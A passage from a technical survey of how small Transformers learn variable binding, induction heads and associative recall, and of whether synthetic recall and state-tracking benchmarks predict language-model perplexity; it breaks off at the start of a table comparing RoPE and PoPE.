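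Patching individual heads showed which ones move the value. Two heads, in layers 6 and 7, are mainly responsible for the first hop, and three others, in layers 7, 8 and 9, handle the second and third. The layer 8 head takes part in both of these later hops, so the model doesn't have an entirely separate mechanism for each hop.

Another experiment suggests how a head finds the right value. Wu and colleagues examined the vector of the token to the right of each equals sign and found 10 directions that predict the digit on that line and 26 that predict the name to the left of the equals sign. Exchanging only the digit directions between two programs changed the answer as expected in 92% of cases, and exchanging only the name directions did so in 87%. The vector at the 8 therefore seems to contain both "b" and "8", so a head at a later "b" can find the name and copy the value. Smolensky's products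 are unnecessary here because each assignment has its own vector.

### What became of the early heuristic

The model kept the line-1 rule to the end of training. When the answer is on line 1 and the question takes two or more hops, the first layer moves the digit to the final colon without following the chain. Patching the colon at layer 2 changed the answer in more than 80% of line-1 programs throughout training. The line-2 rule faded as the chain-following mechanism developed. The finished model seems to use the digit on line 1 as a default, which the chain-following mechanism overrides when the chain leads elsewhere.

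Because the default is tied to the training format, the model fails on some programs of other lengths. Wu and colleagues tested it on programs of 2 to 25 lines. It stayed accurate when the answer was on line 2 or later, but when the answer was on line 1, accuracy dropped sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17. RoPE may be part of the reason. In every training program, the digit on line 1 is 64 places before the final colon, so a head can find it by distance alone. In a program with ten assignments, that distance is 40.

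The ordinary test score of 99.9% does not reflect this weakness, because every test program has the standard length. A model can also score perfectly on a random sample and still fail on other inputs of the usual kind. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, trained restricted Transformers that a program can convert into readable Python code. One model had to replace each symbol in a list with the number of times it occurs. It scored 100% on its test sample, but an automatic search found that it failed on seven copies of the symbol 4. The code showed that the model counted to seven correctly but output six, because no training example had required a seven and the model had no label for it.

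A second model of the same design failed on 42 of the 335,922 possible inputs, or about one in 8,000. After the researchers added examples with larger counts and retrained, all five new models were correct on every input. Checking every input is possible only for very small tasks. For 16-line programs, inspecting the model can instead suggest which unusual inputs to try.

### How general is the learned method?

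Wu and colleagues trained the model on chains of up to four hops and tested it on chains of up to 13. It remained highly accurate unless the answer was on one of the first two lines. They take this as evidence of a systematic method, but the long chains may make the test easier. If the programs still had 16 assignments, only three lines were outside a 13-hop chain, including line 1. A model that ruled out the digit on line 1 would often have only one candidate left.

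The patching results also don't explain how the model could follow 13 hops. If the value advances one hop per layer between layers 6 and 9, the model would run out of layers long before the 13th hop. Even in four-hop programs, Wu and colleagues could not trace the value past the second line of the chain. The model may take larger steps that their interventions missed because they traced only the digit. For example, it could first work out which earlier line each variable ultimately depends on, then fetch the digit.

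Jin, Deng and Wang (2026), in *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It*, found evidence of larger steps in similar programs. Most of their work concerns pretrained models, but they also trained small Transformers from scratch that run the same layers several times. Attention heads in these small models learned to look several lines up a chain at once. The distance they looked back matched the progress made in that layer in 108 of 165 cases, and the progress was greater than that distance in only eight. The heads' reach grows gradually, unlike in the doubling method for k-hop induction.

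Wu and colleagues also conclude that the model tracks only the bindings it needs for the query instead of the whole state of the program. Simple classifiers, trained to read all the variables' values from the vector at the end of each line, recovered at most 31% of the assigned values. But the causal mask rules out the strong form of this conclusion. The query comes last, so nothing the model computes on earlier lines can depend on it. If the 8 reaches the line z=q when the query is z, it reaches that line for every other query too. The model therefore has to process distractor chains the same way as the relevant one, and can choose between them only at the query.

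The classifiers probably failed because they searched for the whole state in one place. The patching results suggest that the model spreads the state over the program, storing each value on the right-hand side of its own line.

### Later experiments on binding

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on the same programs. The closest follow-up, *Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026), combined binding with addition modulo 59. Given b=17 and the question b+19, for example, the model should answer 36. The researchers used a Transformer with two layers and one head per layer, small enough to analyse almost completely.

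In the first layer, attention copies the name in front of each assigned number to that number's position, and copies the two items to be added to the equals sign at the end of the question. In the second layer, attention finds the numbers whose names match and copies them to the equals sign, where the feed-forward part adds them. This is a modified induction head followed by an adder. The model uses the same adder when the question contains plain numbers, which explains how it can add pairs of numbers that never occurred together in training. It answered 99.4% of such questions correctly.

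The model learned to add plain numbers before it learned to bind variables. To learn binding, it needed enough practice, with questions containing two variables about a fifth as frequent as questions containing none. The task has only one hop, so it doesn't test chains.

Neither study establishes whether other training runs produce the same mechanism. Wu and colleagues trained models with six seeds but traced values through only one of them, and Exoo and colleagues also analyzed only one run in detail. Similar accuracy curves don't guarantee similar mechanisms. An easy check would be to test the other five models of Wu and colleagues on short programs with the answer on line 1. If they also failed, the surviving heuristic would be a regular result of this training data.

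*Seeing to Generalize* (2026) did compare mechanisms across runs, on a different binding task. It intervened on text-only models from four seeds and on 11 runs of models trained on images and text. Within each group, the type of mechanism was the same across runs, although the layers where it appeared varied. The text-only models became much less accurate on lists longer than the eight items used in training, while those trained on meaningful images continued to do well.

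The programs of Wu and colleagues also cover only a small part of what programmers mean by variables, with no arithmetic, functions or local names. Their sample program assigns each variable once, and none of the reported tests isolates programs that change a variable's value. Schmidhuber's 1991 car-park task required tracking such changes, since the car's location changed with every trip. A model that always used the first assignment to a name would pass most tests on single-assignment programs but fail when a program reassigned a variable.

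*Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (2026) trained a small Transformer on a much richer language with procedure calls. The model writes out each step, including the values of local variables, so its output serves as its memory.

### Is this symbolic binding?

*How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (2026) takes three requirements for binding from the psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of connectionism. An operation on a variable must be defined for every value the variable can hold, it must work the same way for each value, and the link between variable and value must be recoverable from the result.

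The model of Wu and colleagues comes fairly close. It handles name-digit combinations it never saw in training, and exchanging the name or digit directions usually has the predicted effect. The surviving line-1 rule is an exception, because it depends on the value's position. Marcus also emphasized free generalization to new items, such as applying a grammatical rule to an invented verb. Wu and colleagues did not report the closest equivalent, a test on a program with a symbol that never served as a variable in training.

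They describe the model as learning to bind without explicit architectural support. This is true in that the architecture has no built-in table of variables, but attention already provides lookup by content, which is much of what an addressable memory does. The model had to learn what to store in each token's vector and how to chain the lookups.

Fodor and Pylyshyn could accept this and reply that the network merely implements a symbolic system. Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues went further in that direction in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing in Transformers*, where they hand-built a Transformer that runs a program in a symbolic language. Wu and colleagues' experiment shows that ordinary training can find at least a simple mechanism of this kind. This result doesn't resolve the dilemma, which concerns what explains human thought. But one premise of the 1988 argument, that a network's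 weights are its only memory, does not hold for Transformers, which also keep a vector for every token they have read.

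## Induction heads and associative recall: how retrieval forms during training

The binding model of Wu and colleagues plateaued for thousands of training steps before it learned to match names and copy values. Small models that learn induction-style retrieval plateau in a similar way. Many have only two layers, so researchers can watch the separate parts of the mechanism form.

### The induction circuit

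Models can learn the two-layer method for induction-style retrieval described earlier. In the sequence A B C A, a previous-token head in layer 1 looks up the first A by position and copies it into the vector at B. An induction head in layer 2 then looks up by content, matching the last A against that copy and retrieving B. *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning* (Reddy, 2024) describes how the first head writes its copy into a separate part of the vector, which keeps the model from confusing a token that is A with one that comes after A.

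The two lookups can also happen in the opposite order. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found evidence of this in GPT-2. One head finds the earlier A by content and copies its position, and a later head moves that position forward by one and attends there. This is the hand-built solution to indirect indexing with the offset fixed at +1. The mechanism needs token vectors that contain positions, which GPT-2's learned position encodings provide but RoPE does not.

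Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour because the weights of large models are hard to analyse. They give the model a random sequence of tokens followed by the same sequence again. During the repeat, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current token the first time, and makes the model more likely to predict that token next.

### A sudden change in language models

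Olsson and colleagues followed 34 Transformers through training to study in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text without changing the weights. They measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. In models with more than one layer, this difference jumped from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and then stayed there. A gap of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early on. During the same period, induction heads appeared and the loss curve had a visible bump. The one-layer model showed none of these changes.

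Individual predictions changed the way induction heads would change them. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, models got better at completing the repeated name "Dursley". They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

To test whether the heads cause the improvement, the researchers gave each head a "smeared key", a trainable mix of the current token's key and the previous one's:

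$$k'_j=\lambda k_j+(1-\lambda)k_{j-1},\qquad 0\le\lambda\le 1 .$$

A single head can then match the token before position $j$ and copy the token at $j$ without needing a previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models also developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier. The researchers also removed induction heads from small trained models and found that, in those without feed-forward layers, almost all in-context learning came from these heads.

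The evidence for large models is weaker. Olsson and colleagues did not ablate their full-scale models and had only 15 snapshots of each one's training, so changes at somewhat different times could look simultaneous. They also point out a possible common cause, which is that the model may be learning at this stage to combine heads across layers in general, producing induction heads along with other mechanisms. A more recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still cites ablations in attention-only models as the causal evidence.

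Literal copying also can't explain all in-context learning. After "France Paris, Japan Tokyo, Peru", the right continuation is Lima, which doesn't occur earlier. Olsson and colleagues suggest that some induction heads match by similarity instead. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one induction head handled lines such as "June lion: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. The head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type, compared with the 25% expected from even attention across four equally common types. Because this is one of a few hand-picked heads, it shows that such matching is possible, but not how much in-context learning depends on it.

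### When training favours retrieval over memorization

A model can often answer either by using the context or by recalling its training data. Reddy built a task in which both work. The network sees eight items, each followed by its label, and then has to label a new item. At least one of the eight belongs to the same class as the new item, so the network can copy the matching item's label from the context. Each class also keeps the same label throughout training, so the network can instead memorize which label goes with each class.

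Memorizing takes longer when there are more classes, and the network was then more likely to learn retrieval. Retrieval also became more likely when several items in a sequence came from the same class, as when a rare name occurs repeatedly in one article. But if some training sequences contained an item of the right class only by chance, the network always ended up memorizing.

When all classes were equally common, the network usually learned one method, memorizing the classes or using the context, at the expense of the other. It learned both when class frequencies followed Zipf's law, under which the second most common class is half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on. It then memorized the common classes and used the context for the rest. In Reddy's explanation, whichever method the network learns first removes most of the error, which leaves little feedback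 for learning the other.

Earlier work by Singh and others found that retrieval can fade with further training after a model has learned it. Reddy did not see this, and suggests that larger networks may slowly memorize a finite training set.

### Why success comes after a plateau

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer models on a smaller version of the task. Each sequence contained two images of handwritten characters with their labels, followed by another image from one of the two classes. The labels changed at random between sequences, so memorizing them did not help. Accuracy first settled at 50%, rather than the 20% expected from guessing among the five possible labels, because the models had learned that the answer was one of the two labels in the sequence. Later it rose suddenly to 99.99%. The trained models also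 worked on new characters and on pairs of labels that had not occurred together in training.

To find out what delayed success, Singh and colleagues supplied parts of the circuit in finished form from the start of training, a method they call clamping.

| Part supplied from the start | What happened to the loss |
|---|---|
| None | plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 steps |
| Previous-token attention pattern | much the same |
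| All of the layer-1 step | plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 steps |
| Copying the label to the output | short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 steps |
| Layer-1 step and copying | nearly smooth decline |
| Everything except copying | smooth decline |

They conclude that three parts have to develop together: the layer-1 step, the matching in layer 2 and the copying of the label to the output. A toy calculation, simplified from theirs, shows why this could produce a plateau. Suppose the parts have strengths $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the model succeeds when their product is 1. With a loss of $\tfrac12(1-abc)^2$, training pushes $a$ upward with a force of

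$$-\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial a}=bc\,(1-abc).$$

If all three start at 0.01, this force is about 0.0001. If $b$ and $c$ are already 1, it is 0.99, almost 10,000 times as large. Each part therefore learns very slowly until the others have made some progress, and then all three improve quickly.

The same experiments explain why different kinds of data delay success. Singh and colleagues found that adding more classes slowed the learning of matching but not copying, while adding more labels slowed copying but not matching.

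The partial solution on the plateau may help the model learn retrieval. Reddy's task had 32 possible labels, eight of which appeared in each sequence, so learning to guess among those eight raised accuracy from about 3% to 12.5%. When Reddy used only eight labels, all of which appeared in every sequence, guessing among the labels in the context gave no advantage, and only two of six runs learned retrieval. The other four slowly settled on a worse solution. Six runs are few, but a simple mathematical model of the training process shows the same split. In that model, better attention reduces the loss much only after learning to guess has prepared the output layer.

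Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, worked out the order in which the parts appear. They used a simplified two-layer model that reads $N$ pairs of items and labels and then has to label one of the items again. Under further assumptions, including weights that start at zero, they proved that the output step forms first, the matching second and the previous-token attention last. The reasons are as follows:

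- **Output:** Untrained attention averages everything in the context. That average contains a little of the correct label, so the output layer can start learning at once.
- **Matching:** The label right after an item is the first one that can see it, and averages over fewer tokens than later labels do. It therefore contains slightly more of that item than they do, which is enough for the second layer to start matching.
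- **Previous-token attention:** Once the other two parts work, looking exactly one place back greatly reduces the error, so the model learns it quickly.

The circuit's first step is therefore the last to form. This fits with Singh and colleagues' finding that supplying the previous-token attention pattern hardly changed training, although their sequences had only two pairs. With many pairs, the faint signal that starts the matching is much weaker, so supplying the pattern would probably help more.

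Muşat and colleagues also proved that the time until the circuit forms grows with $N^2$, so going from 4 pairs to 64 would take roughly 256 times as long. A model that has learned nothing when training stops may therefore still be on the plateau before the circuit forms. This is a particular problem when researchers compare only a few seeds.

*Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024) found that in-context learning can also appear abruptly in a one-layer Transformer, so a sudden improvement does not prove that a model has formed a two-layer circuit.

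Conversely, a change that looks gradual may be sudden. In *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 models on ordinary text and describe their induction heads as developing gradually. But in the run on their largest dataset, the average induction score rose from 0.0003 to 0.03 between steps 500 and 1,000, and the number of induction heads rose from 4 to 24. There are no measurements between those steps, so the rise could have been steady or sudden. The count is also somewhat noisy. The method found four induction heads before training, and with 144 heads and 21 possible distances, chance alone would produce about seven.

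### Associative recall and its shortcuts

Associative recall turns induction into a test. In an example from Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, the model reads

`A 6 I 9 C 7 P 1 S 4 D 2`

and then the key C, for which the answer is 7. The multi-query version, MQAR, might also ask for A and D. *ZeroS* (2026) states the rule formally: if the current token equals an earlier key at position $j$, the correct output is the token at position $j+1$. This is exactly what an induction head computes.

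*Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu et al., 2023) introduced multi-query associative recall (MQAR) because the older associative recall test had become too easy. The older test had one query at a fixed position and usually fewer than 50 different tokens. Some models without attention solved it perfectly but still had trouble recalling earlier phrases in real text. MQAR has several queries at varying positions, and its vocabulary has more tokens than the model's vectors have dimensions, so a model can't give each token its own dimension.

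The usual vocabulary has 8,192 tokens, but other details vary. Okpekpe and Orvieto let the same token serve as a key in one sequence and a value in another. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) reserves half the vocabulary for keys and half for values, so a model can tell a token's role from the token alone. In *Memory by Design* (2026), sequences range from 64 tokens with 4 pairs to 256 tokens with 64 pairs, and more than half of the training examples have only 4 pairs. If the circuit forms much faster with few pairs, these short examples may help a model learn the long ones.

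A model can pass MQAR without the standard two-layer circuit. Okpekpe and Orvieto found that a one-layer Transformer scored 2%, in line with the proof that one small attention layer can't do induction. When they added a short convolution, which mixes each token with its neighbours before attention, it scored 99%. In the example above, the convolution can mix the C into the key vector at 7. The query C then matches that position directly, and the head copies the 7. The convolution takes the place of the previous-token head, much like the smeared keys of Olsson and colleagues.

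Adding the convolution to the keys alone was enough, as this explanation predicts. Adding it to the values alone also worked, which is harder to explain. If a convolution mixes in only earlier tokens, the value vector at C still doesn't contain the 7 that comes next.

Mamba, a state-space model, also solved the task with one layer, scoring 99%, and 98% without its built-in convolution. Presumably it can do this because its recurrent state can carry each key forward to the value after it. Reaching these scores required careful tuning of the learning rate.

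The one-layer Transformer's loss dropped suddenly, though its accuracy hardly changed. Okpekpe and Orvieto suggest that the model was trying to form induction heads, but it may have learned only to guess among the values in the sequence. With 16 pairs, guessing would reduce the loss from about 9 to 2.8 but raise accuracy to only about 6%. It would also explain why the one-layer Transformers recalled about one pair per sequence however many pairs there were, since guessing at random among $K$ values for $K$ queries gives one correct answer on average.

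A high MQAR score doesn't show how a model retrieves the answer. For example, one recurrent design in *Memory by Design* has convolutions four tokens wide on its queries, keys and values, so it doesn't have to learn to link neighbouring tokens. Researchers could put ten filler tokens between each key and its value to see how much of a model's score depends on this shortcut.

### How RoPE produces previous-token heads

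Most current language models use RoPE and have no smeared keys. In *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain how a head in these models can attend at a fixed distance. They examined versions of Gemma, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In heads that do this, the queries point in nearly the same direction for every token before RoPE rotates them, and so do the keys. The attention score therefore depends almost entirely on the distance between tokens.

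Several rotation speeds together can single out one distance. For example, one pair might turn by 1 radian per place and another by 0.3, with both matching best one place back.

| Distance | Fast pair | Slower pair | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 1.50 |
| 7 | 0.96 | −0.23 | 0.73 |

The fast pair distinguishes neighbouring tokens, but its value almost repeats six positions further back. The slower pair lowers the total there. Cheng and colleagues found that fast and medium-speed pairs produce the pattern, while the slowest contribute little.

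The pattern also appeared on random text, so it doesn't depend on meaning. Some heads attended 0, 1 or 2 positions back, and others more than 500. Heads that attend one position back can supply the first step of the induction circuit.

Nearly identical keys also prevent the interference from content that, according to Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, causes RoPE to fail at indirect indexing. Urrutia and colleagues saw the same solution in a small indexing model, and large-scale training also produces it in these heads, at least when the distance is fixed.

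### Removing induction heads

If a trained model fails a test after researchers remove a head, the rest of the model can't make up for the loss on that test. This causal evidence is stronger than the observation that heads and abilities appear together. But removing a head can also disturb later layers that depend on its output for other reasons, so a good experiment removes the same number of other heads as a control.

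An attention head may be important even if the model still succeeds when that head alone is removed. Singh and colleagues trained a model with eight heads in its second layer. Removing the strongest induction head lowered accuracy by only about 1%, and removing any other single head made almost no difference. But the strongest head alone reached 98% accuracy, and the other seven together reached about the same without it.

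Ablation after training can't establish that a model needed a particular head to learn. Singh and colleagues tested this by training models with only one working head in the second layer. The model learned the task whichever head they kept, but more slowly.

Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, removed all induction heads at once from pretrained Qwen2.5 models. Their sequences repeated short blocks that contained the same tokens in different orders, such as b c a and c b a. Here a follows c in the first block and b follows it in the second, so the model has to use the context to choose between them. Without induction heads, the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter models fell to chance, while the 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads, chosen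 at random, had little or no effect.

This is strong evidence that the two smaller models depend on induction heads for this task. The largest may retrieve some of the answers another way, or the selection may have missed some of its induction heads.

Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, tested larger models but measured a much weaker behaviour. They gave each model 500 words in random order, repeated one from the middle, and measured the probability the model assigned to the word that had originally followed it. The table gives this probability, as a percentage, for the instruction-tuned models after the heads with the highest induction scores were removed.

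| Heads removed | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.300 | 0.417 | 0.354 | 0.065 |
| 10 | 3.587 | 0.144 | 0.262 | 0.065 |
| 100 | 1.424 | 0.018 | 0.157 | 0.060 |
| 300 | 1.485 | 0.031 | 0.113 | 0.059 |

As the number of removed heads rose from 1 to 100, the probability fell to about a third of its starting value in Mistral and to less than a twentieth in Qwen. But most of these probabilities were tiny to begin with. An even spread over the 500 words would give each one 0.2%. Qwen and Gemma started at only about twice that level, and Llama started below it. One repeated word is weak evidence that the whole list is about to repeat, so there was little basis for predicting the next word confidently.

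Removing random heads as a control unexpectedly raised the probability in every model except the base version of Gemma, so the decline after removing induction heads isn't just general damage. Bajaj and colleagues suggest that some of the other heads normally work against this kind of recall. If so, the size of the effect depends on the balance between opposing heads and doesn't directly measure how much induction heads contribute. The groups were also less distinct than their labels suggest, because most heads in a model had similar induction scores.

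In a more practical test, Llama and Qwen had to copy a new 14-letter list after examples of other lists being copied. Removing induction heads reduced their accuracy more than removing random heads did. Mistral and Gemma did not learn the task reliably enough to test. These experiments concern recall in order, and Bajaj and colleagues note that other work suggests more abstract in-context learning also relies on other mechanisms.

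Removing a previous-token head can test whether an induction head depends on it as the two-layer circuit predicts. Saanum and colleagues removed one from Qwen2.5-1.5B and observed an induction head in the next layer. The induction head still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it almost entirely lost the ability to select the ones from the right context. They conclude that the previous-token head carries information about the wider context as well as the neighbouring token. It is also possible that other previous-token heads kept supplying the neighbouring token. Singh and colleagues found three previous-token heads in their small model, each of which could support at least one of the strongest induction heads. Removing all previous-token heads together would help distinguish these explanations.

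## Do results on small tasks predict results on language?

Researchers use tests such as MQAR partly because they hope to compare network designs without training large models. They assume that a design that does better on small tasks will also make a better language model. Even if the tests rank designs correctly, they may not predict how large the difference will be on language. One design might score 80 points higher than another on a probe but do only 1% better on text.

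Most of the studies measure language performance by perplexity, the exponential of a model's average loss per token in nats. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

### The recall gap

The case for recall tests rests largely on *Zoology*. Arora and colleagues trained 17 language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters on the Pile, a large text collection. Some were Transformers, and most of the others used gated convolutions. A convolution combines earlier tokens using weights that depend only on how far back each token is, and gating multiplies the result by a transformed copy of the input. Gated-convolution models had matched attention models on older recall tests, but on text their perplexity was up to 2.1 points higher.

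To locate the gap, the researchers picked out tokens that a model could predict by recall from earlier in the text. If an article mentions Tim Rice twice, the second "Rice" counts because the pair has already occurred. They left out pairs that were common in the training data, since a model could have memorized those. The remaining recall tokens made up 6.4% of the text. The table gives perplexities for models of 125 to 169 million parameters.

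| Model | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 11.01 | 2.16 | 12.45 |
| Hyena (gated convolution) | 11.60 | 5.00 | 12.28 |
| RWKV (gated convolution) | 11.64 | 5.70 | 12.29 |
| H3 (gated convolution) | 12.06 | 6.75 | 12.60 |
| Convolution without gating | 16.98 | 25.62 | 16.46 |

Hyena's loss on recall tokens is 0.84 nats higher than attention's. Averaged over the whole text, that adds about 0.054 nats, which is the entire gap between the two models. On the other tokens, Hyena does slightly better than attention. Across the models compared, recall tokens account for 82% of the gap on average. Even a Hyena model 20 times as large as a 70-million-parameter attention model did worse on recall tokens, with a perplexity of 3.43 compared with 2.41.

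Arora and colleagues designed MQAR after finding the gap on text, so its agreement with those results is partly by design. A better test is whether a change that helps on the probe also helps on text. They added input-dependent operations to a convolution model, for example attention that applies only where a pair of tokens repeats. With such operations in fewer than 10% of its layers, the model solved MQAR and outperformed the Transformer on the Pile. They placed the attention using the same rule that defined the recall tokens, an advantage that an ordinary design would not have, but versions that learned where to attend also closed the gap.

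### Choosing designs with six small tasks

Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*, started from the probes instead. They assembled six tasks that take only minutes to train:

- recall of key–value pairs
- recall when keys and values span several tokens
- recall among distractors
- copying selected tokens
- compressing a sequence into a single token
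- memorizing a fixed table

They used the scores to choose promising designs, then trained more than 500 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The best designs were hybrids, which alternate different kinds of layers. For the same amount of computation, the hybrids reached up to 20% lower perplexity than the best Transformer, convolutional and recurrent models.

The designs' rankings on the synthetic tasks correlated with their rankings by compute-optimal perplexity, which is the perplexity a design reaches when a fixed amount of computation is split as well as possible between model size and training text. The correlation was particularly strong among designs of the same class. A rank correlation uses only the order of the results, so it can't predict how much better one design will be than another.

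Poli and colleagues also found that such comparisons need recurrent models with states of the same size, because a layer can store more pairs simply by having a larger state. One common technique turns a head with 32 entries into a state of 32 × 32 = 1,024 numbers. If the sizes differ, a recall test may mostly measure how much memory each model has.

### What 24 designs can and can't do

*Tasklets*, from November 2026, covers far more designs, with 24 architectures sorted into families. Zuhri and colleagues made the recurrent states smaller than the sequences so that a model could not store a whole sequence.

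| Family | Memory | Recall and copying | State tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | keeps every token | strong | near zero |
| Delta-rule recurrent networks | fixed size, replaces old values | some close to attention | near zero |
| Diagonal recurrent networks, including Mamba | fixed size, scales each entry separately | mostly weak | near zero |
| Nonlinear recurrent networks (LSTM and GRU) | fixed size, nonlinear updates | weak | much better |

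The remaining two designs are hybrids. The delta rule improves on linear attention, which keeps a running total and never removes anything from it. If a program sets a=7 and later a=2, linear attention returns 9 for a. A delta-rule network first looks up the stored 7 and adds only the difference, −5, so it can return 2.

State tracking means updating a hidden value with every token. In one task, the model keeps a running sum and gives its last digit, so 2 7 5 becomes 2 9 4. In the other, it combines a series of rearrangements of five objects. As in the recall tasks, an example counts as correct only if every answer is right, so a model can score near zero even if it gets most individual answers right.

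An LSTM therefore looks poor on recall and excellent on state tracking. A model's rank by number of tasks solved depends on how many tasks of each kind the benchmark contains, and modeling text may not require these abilities in the same proportions. Zuhri and colleagues trained no language models, so *Tasklets* can't show which tasks matter for language. Its scores also come from a single seed.

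Dubinin, Orvieto and Effenberger (2026), in *Improved State Mixing in Higher-order and Block Diagonal Linear Recurrent Networks*, tested several of these designs on both kinds of problem. They trained one-layer models on synthetic tasks, and they trained language models with about 210 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of web text. In the needle test, a language model has to retrieve an item hidden in a long context, and guessing at random would score 25%. BD-LRU is one of the two designs they propose.

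| Model | Synthetic recall (%) | Five-object rearrangements (%) | Needle test (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 100 | 100 | 23.0 | 31.6 |
| BD-LRU, blocks of four | 100 | 88.2 | 27.5 | 20.4 |
| Mamba2 | 100 | 26.1 | 28.5 | 18.7 |
| DeltaNet (delta rule) | 100 | 14.0 | 99.0 | 16.6 |

All four models scored 100% on synthetic recall, so that task couldn't rank them, but only DeltaNet succeeded at needle-in-a-haystack retrieval. The harder rearrangement task separated the models, but ranked them in exactly the opposite order from perplexity. Dubinin and colleagues explain that predicting web text depends mostly on local patterns and retrieval, and that few tokens require tracking a hidden state.

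Perplexity also doesn't measure some abilities. DeltaNet, the best language model here, scored 33% on detecting corrupted anagrams, where chance is 50%, while Mamba2 scored 63%. So a state-tracking probe may predict perplexity poorly and still be informative about tasks that require tracking structure.

### Are recall and copying too shallow?

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, objects that small, shallow models can easily solve recall and copying, so these tasks don't test what deep networks are for. Allen-Zhu also rejects length generalization as a basis for comparing architectures, because it varies too much with the seed and the order of training. The paper offers five other tasks, which a model has to solve without writing out its reasoning:

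- **Depo** tests depth. The model reads a shuffled list of links, such as a→c, b→a and c→b, and must say where a given number of steps leads. Two steps from a lead to b. The largest version has up to 375 nodes and eight steps.
- **Brevo** tests breadth. The model must list everything that an item depends on, directly or indirectly, in a valid order.
- **Capo** measures how many facts from invented biographies a model stores per parameter, after seeing each biography 100 times.
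- **Mano** requires arithmetic modulo 23, with expressions of up to 16 operations.
- **Lano** tests hierarchical structure like that of a grammar.

On these tasks, Transformers and Gated DeltaNet, a delta-rule design, were best at complex reasoning. Mamba2 was good at storing knowledge but weaker at reasoning, and GLA, a form of linear attention, did worst throughout. Despite the objection, the ranking for reasoning is much like the one *Tasklets* found for recall. The main new finding from the harder tasks is that the architectures rank differently on storing knowledge.

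The experiments also exposed a confounder in the comparison between GLA and Mamba2. Allen-Zhu added "Canon layers", which mix each token with its close neighbours, usually through a convolution four tokens wide. GLA then went from one step to four on Depo and overtook Mamba2. Removing Mamba2's built-in convolution reduced it to GLA's original level, so Mamba2 had ranked higher because of this small component, which GLA lacked.

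Short convolutions may also affect the results in *Tasklets*. All six of its delta-rule designs include one, while GLA and the plain Transformer do not. Such a convolution makes recall much easier, as it did in Okpekpe and Orvieto's one-layer Transformers. It can't explain all the results, since Mamba has one too and still trailed at copying.

Allen-Zhu then trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of real text. Changing only the random seed could shift benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points, enough to hide many differences between architectures. Several findings from the synthetic tasks still held. Canon layers raised GLA to the level of Mamba2 and Gated DeltaNet, and Transformers without positional encoding to the level of Transformers with RoPE. Linear models lagged behind Transformers on tasks that relied heavily on retrieval.

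With Canon layers everywhere, Transformers handled two to four times as many steps as linear models on the synthetic tasks. This finding about depth could not be checked on real text, because after training on such text every model failed at even two steps. In one test, the models were given the birth years of three people and told that three others were born in the same years, but they could only guess the years of the second group. Allen-Zhu argues that better training data would reveal the differences in depth. If so, the deeper tasks predict how designs will compare in future, but at this scale only the retrieval finding showed up, and a shallow test could also have produced it.

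### Two retrieval tasks, two rankings

The best architecture can differ even between two tests of retrieval. Pantazopoulos and colleagues compared Transformers, Mamba models and hybrids of the two, at about the same size. On n-gram retrieval, hybrids learned fastest, needing about a tenth as much data as pure Mamba models, with the RoPE Transformer in between. The hybrids also stayed nearly perfect on inputs several times longer than those in training.

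In position retrieval, the model must name the position of a given token. The RoPE Transformer needed the fewest examples to learn this, about 7 million. Hybrids needed about 12 million, and pure Mamba models did not learn the task in 20 million. The researchers attribute the difference to how the models represent positions. Mamba layers give neighbouring positions similar vectors, which may make it harder to name one exactly.

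Poli and colleagues found that hybrids were the best language models, so n-gram retrieval would have been the better predictor. This is plausible, because text often repeats phrases, but predicting it rarely requires the index of a word. The comparison is rough, though, because the two groups built different hybrids, and Pantazopoulos and colleagues leave tests on full-scale language modelling to future work.

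### PoPE on text, music and DNA

PoPE beats RoPE by 84 percentage points on indirect indexing, and this large lead makes PoPE a good test of the difference between ranking and margin. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues also compared the two encodings on real data, reporting perplexity for text and loss in nats for everything else.

| Data | RoPE | PoPE | Loss saved (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
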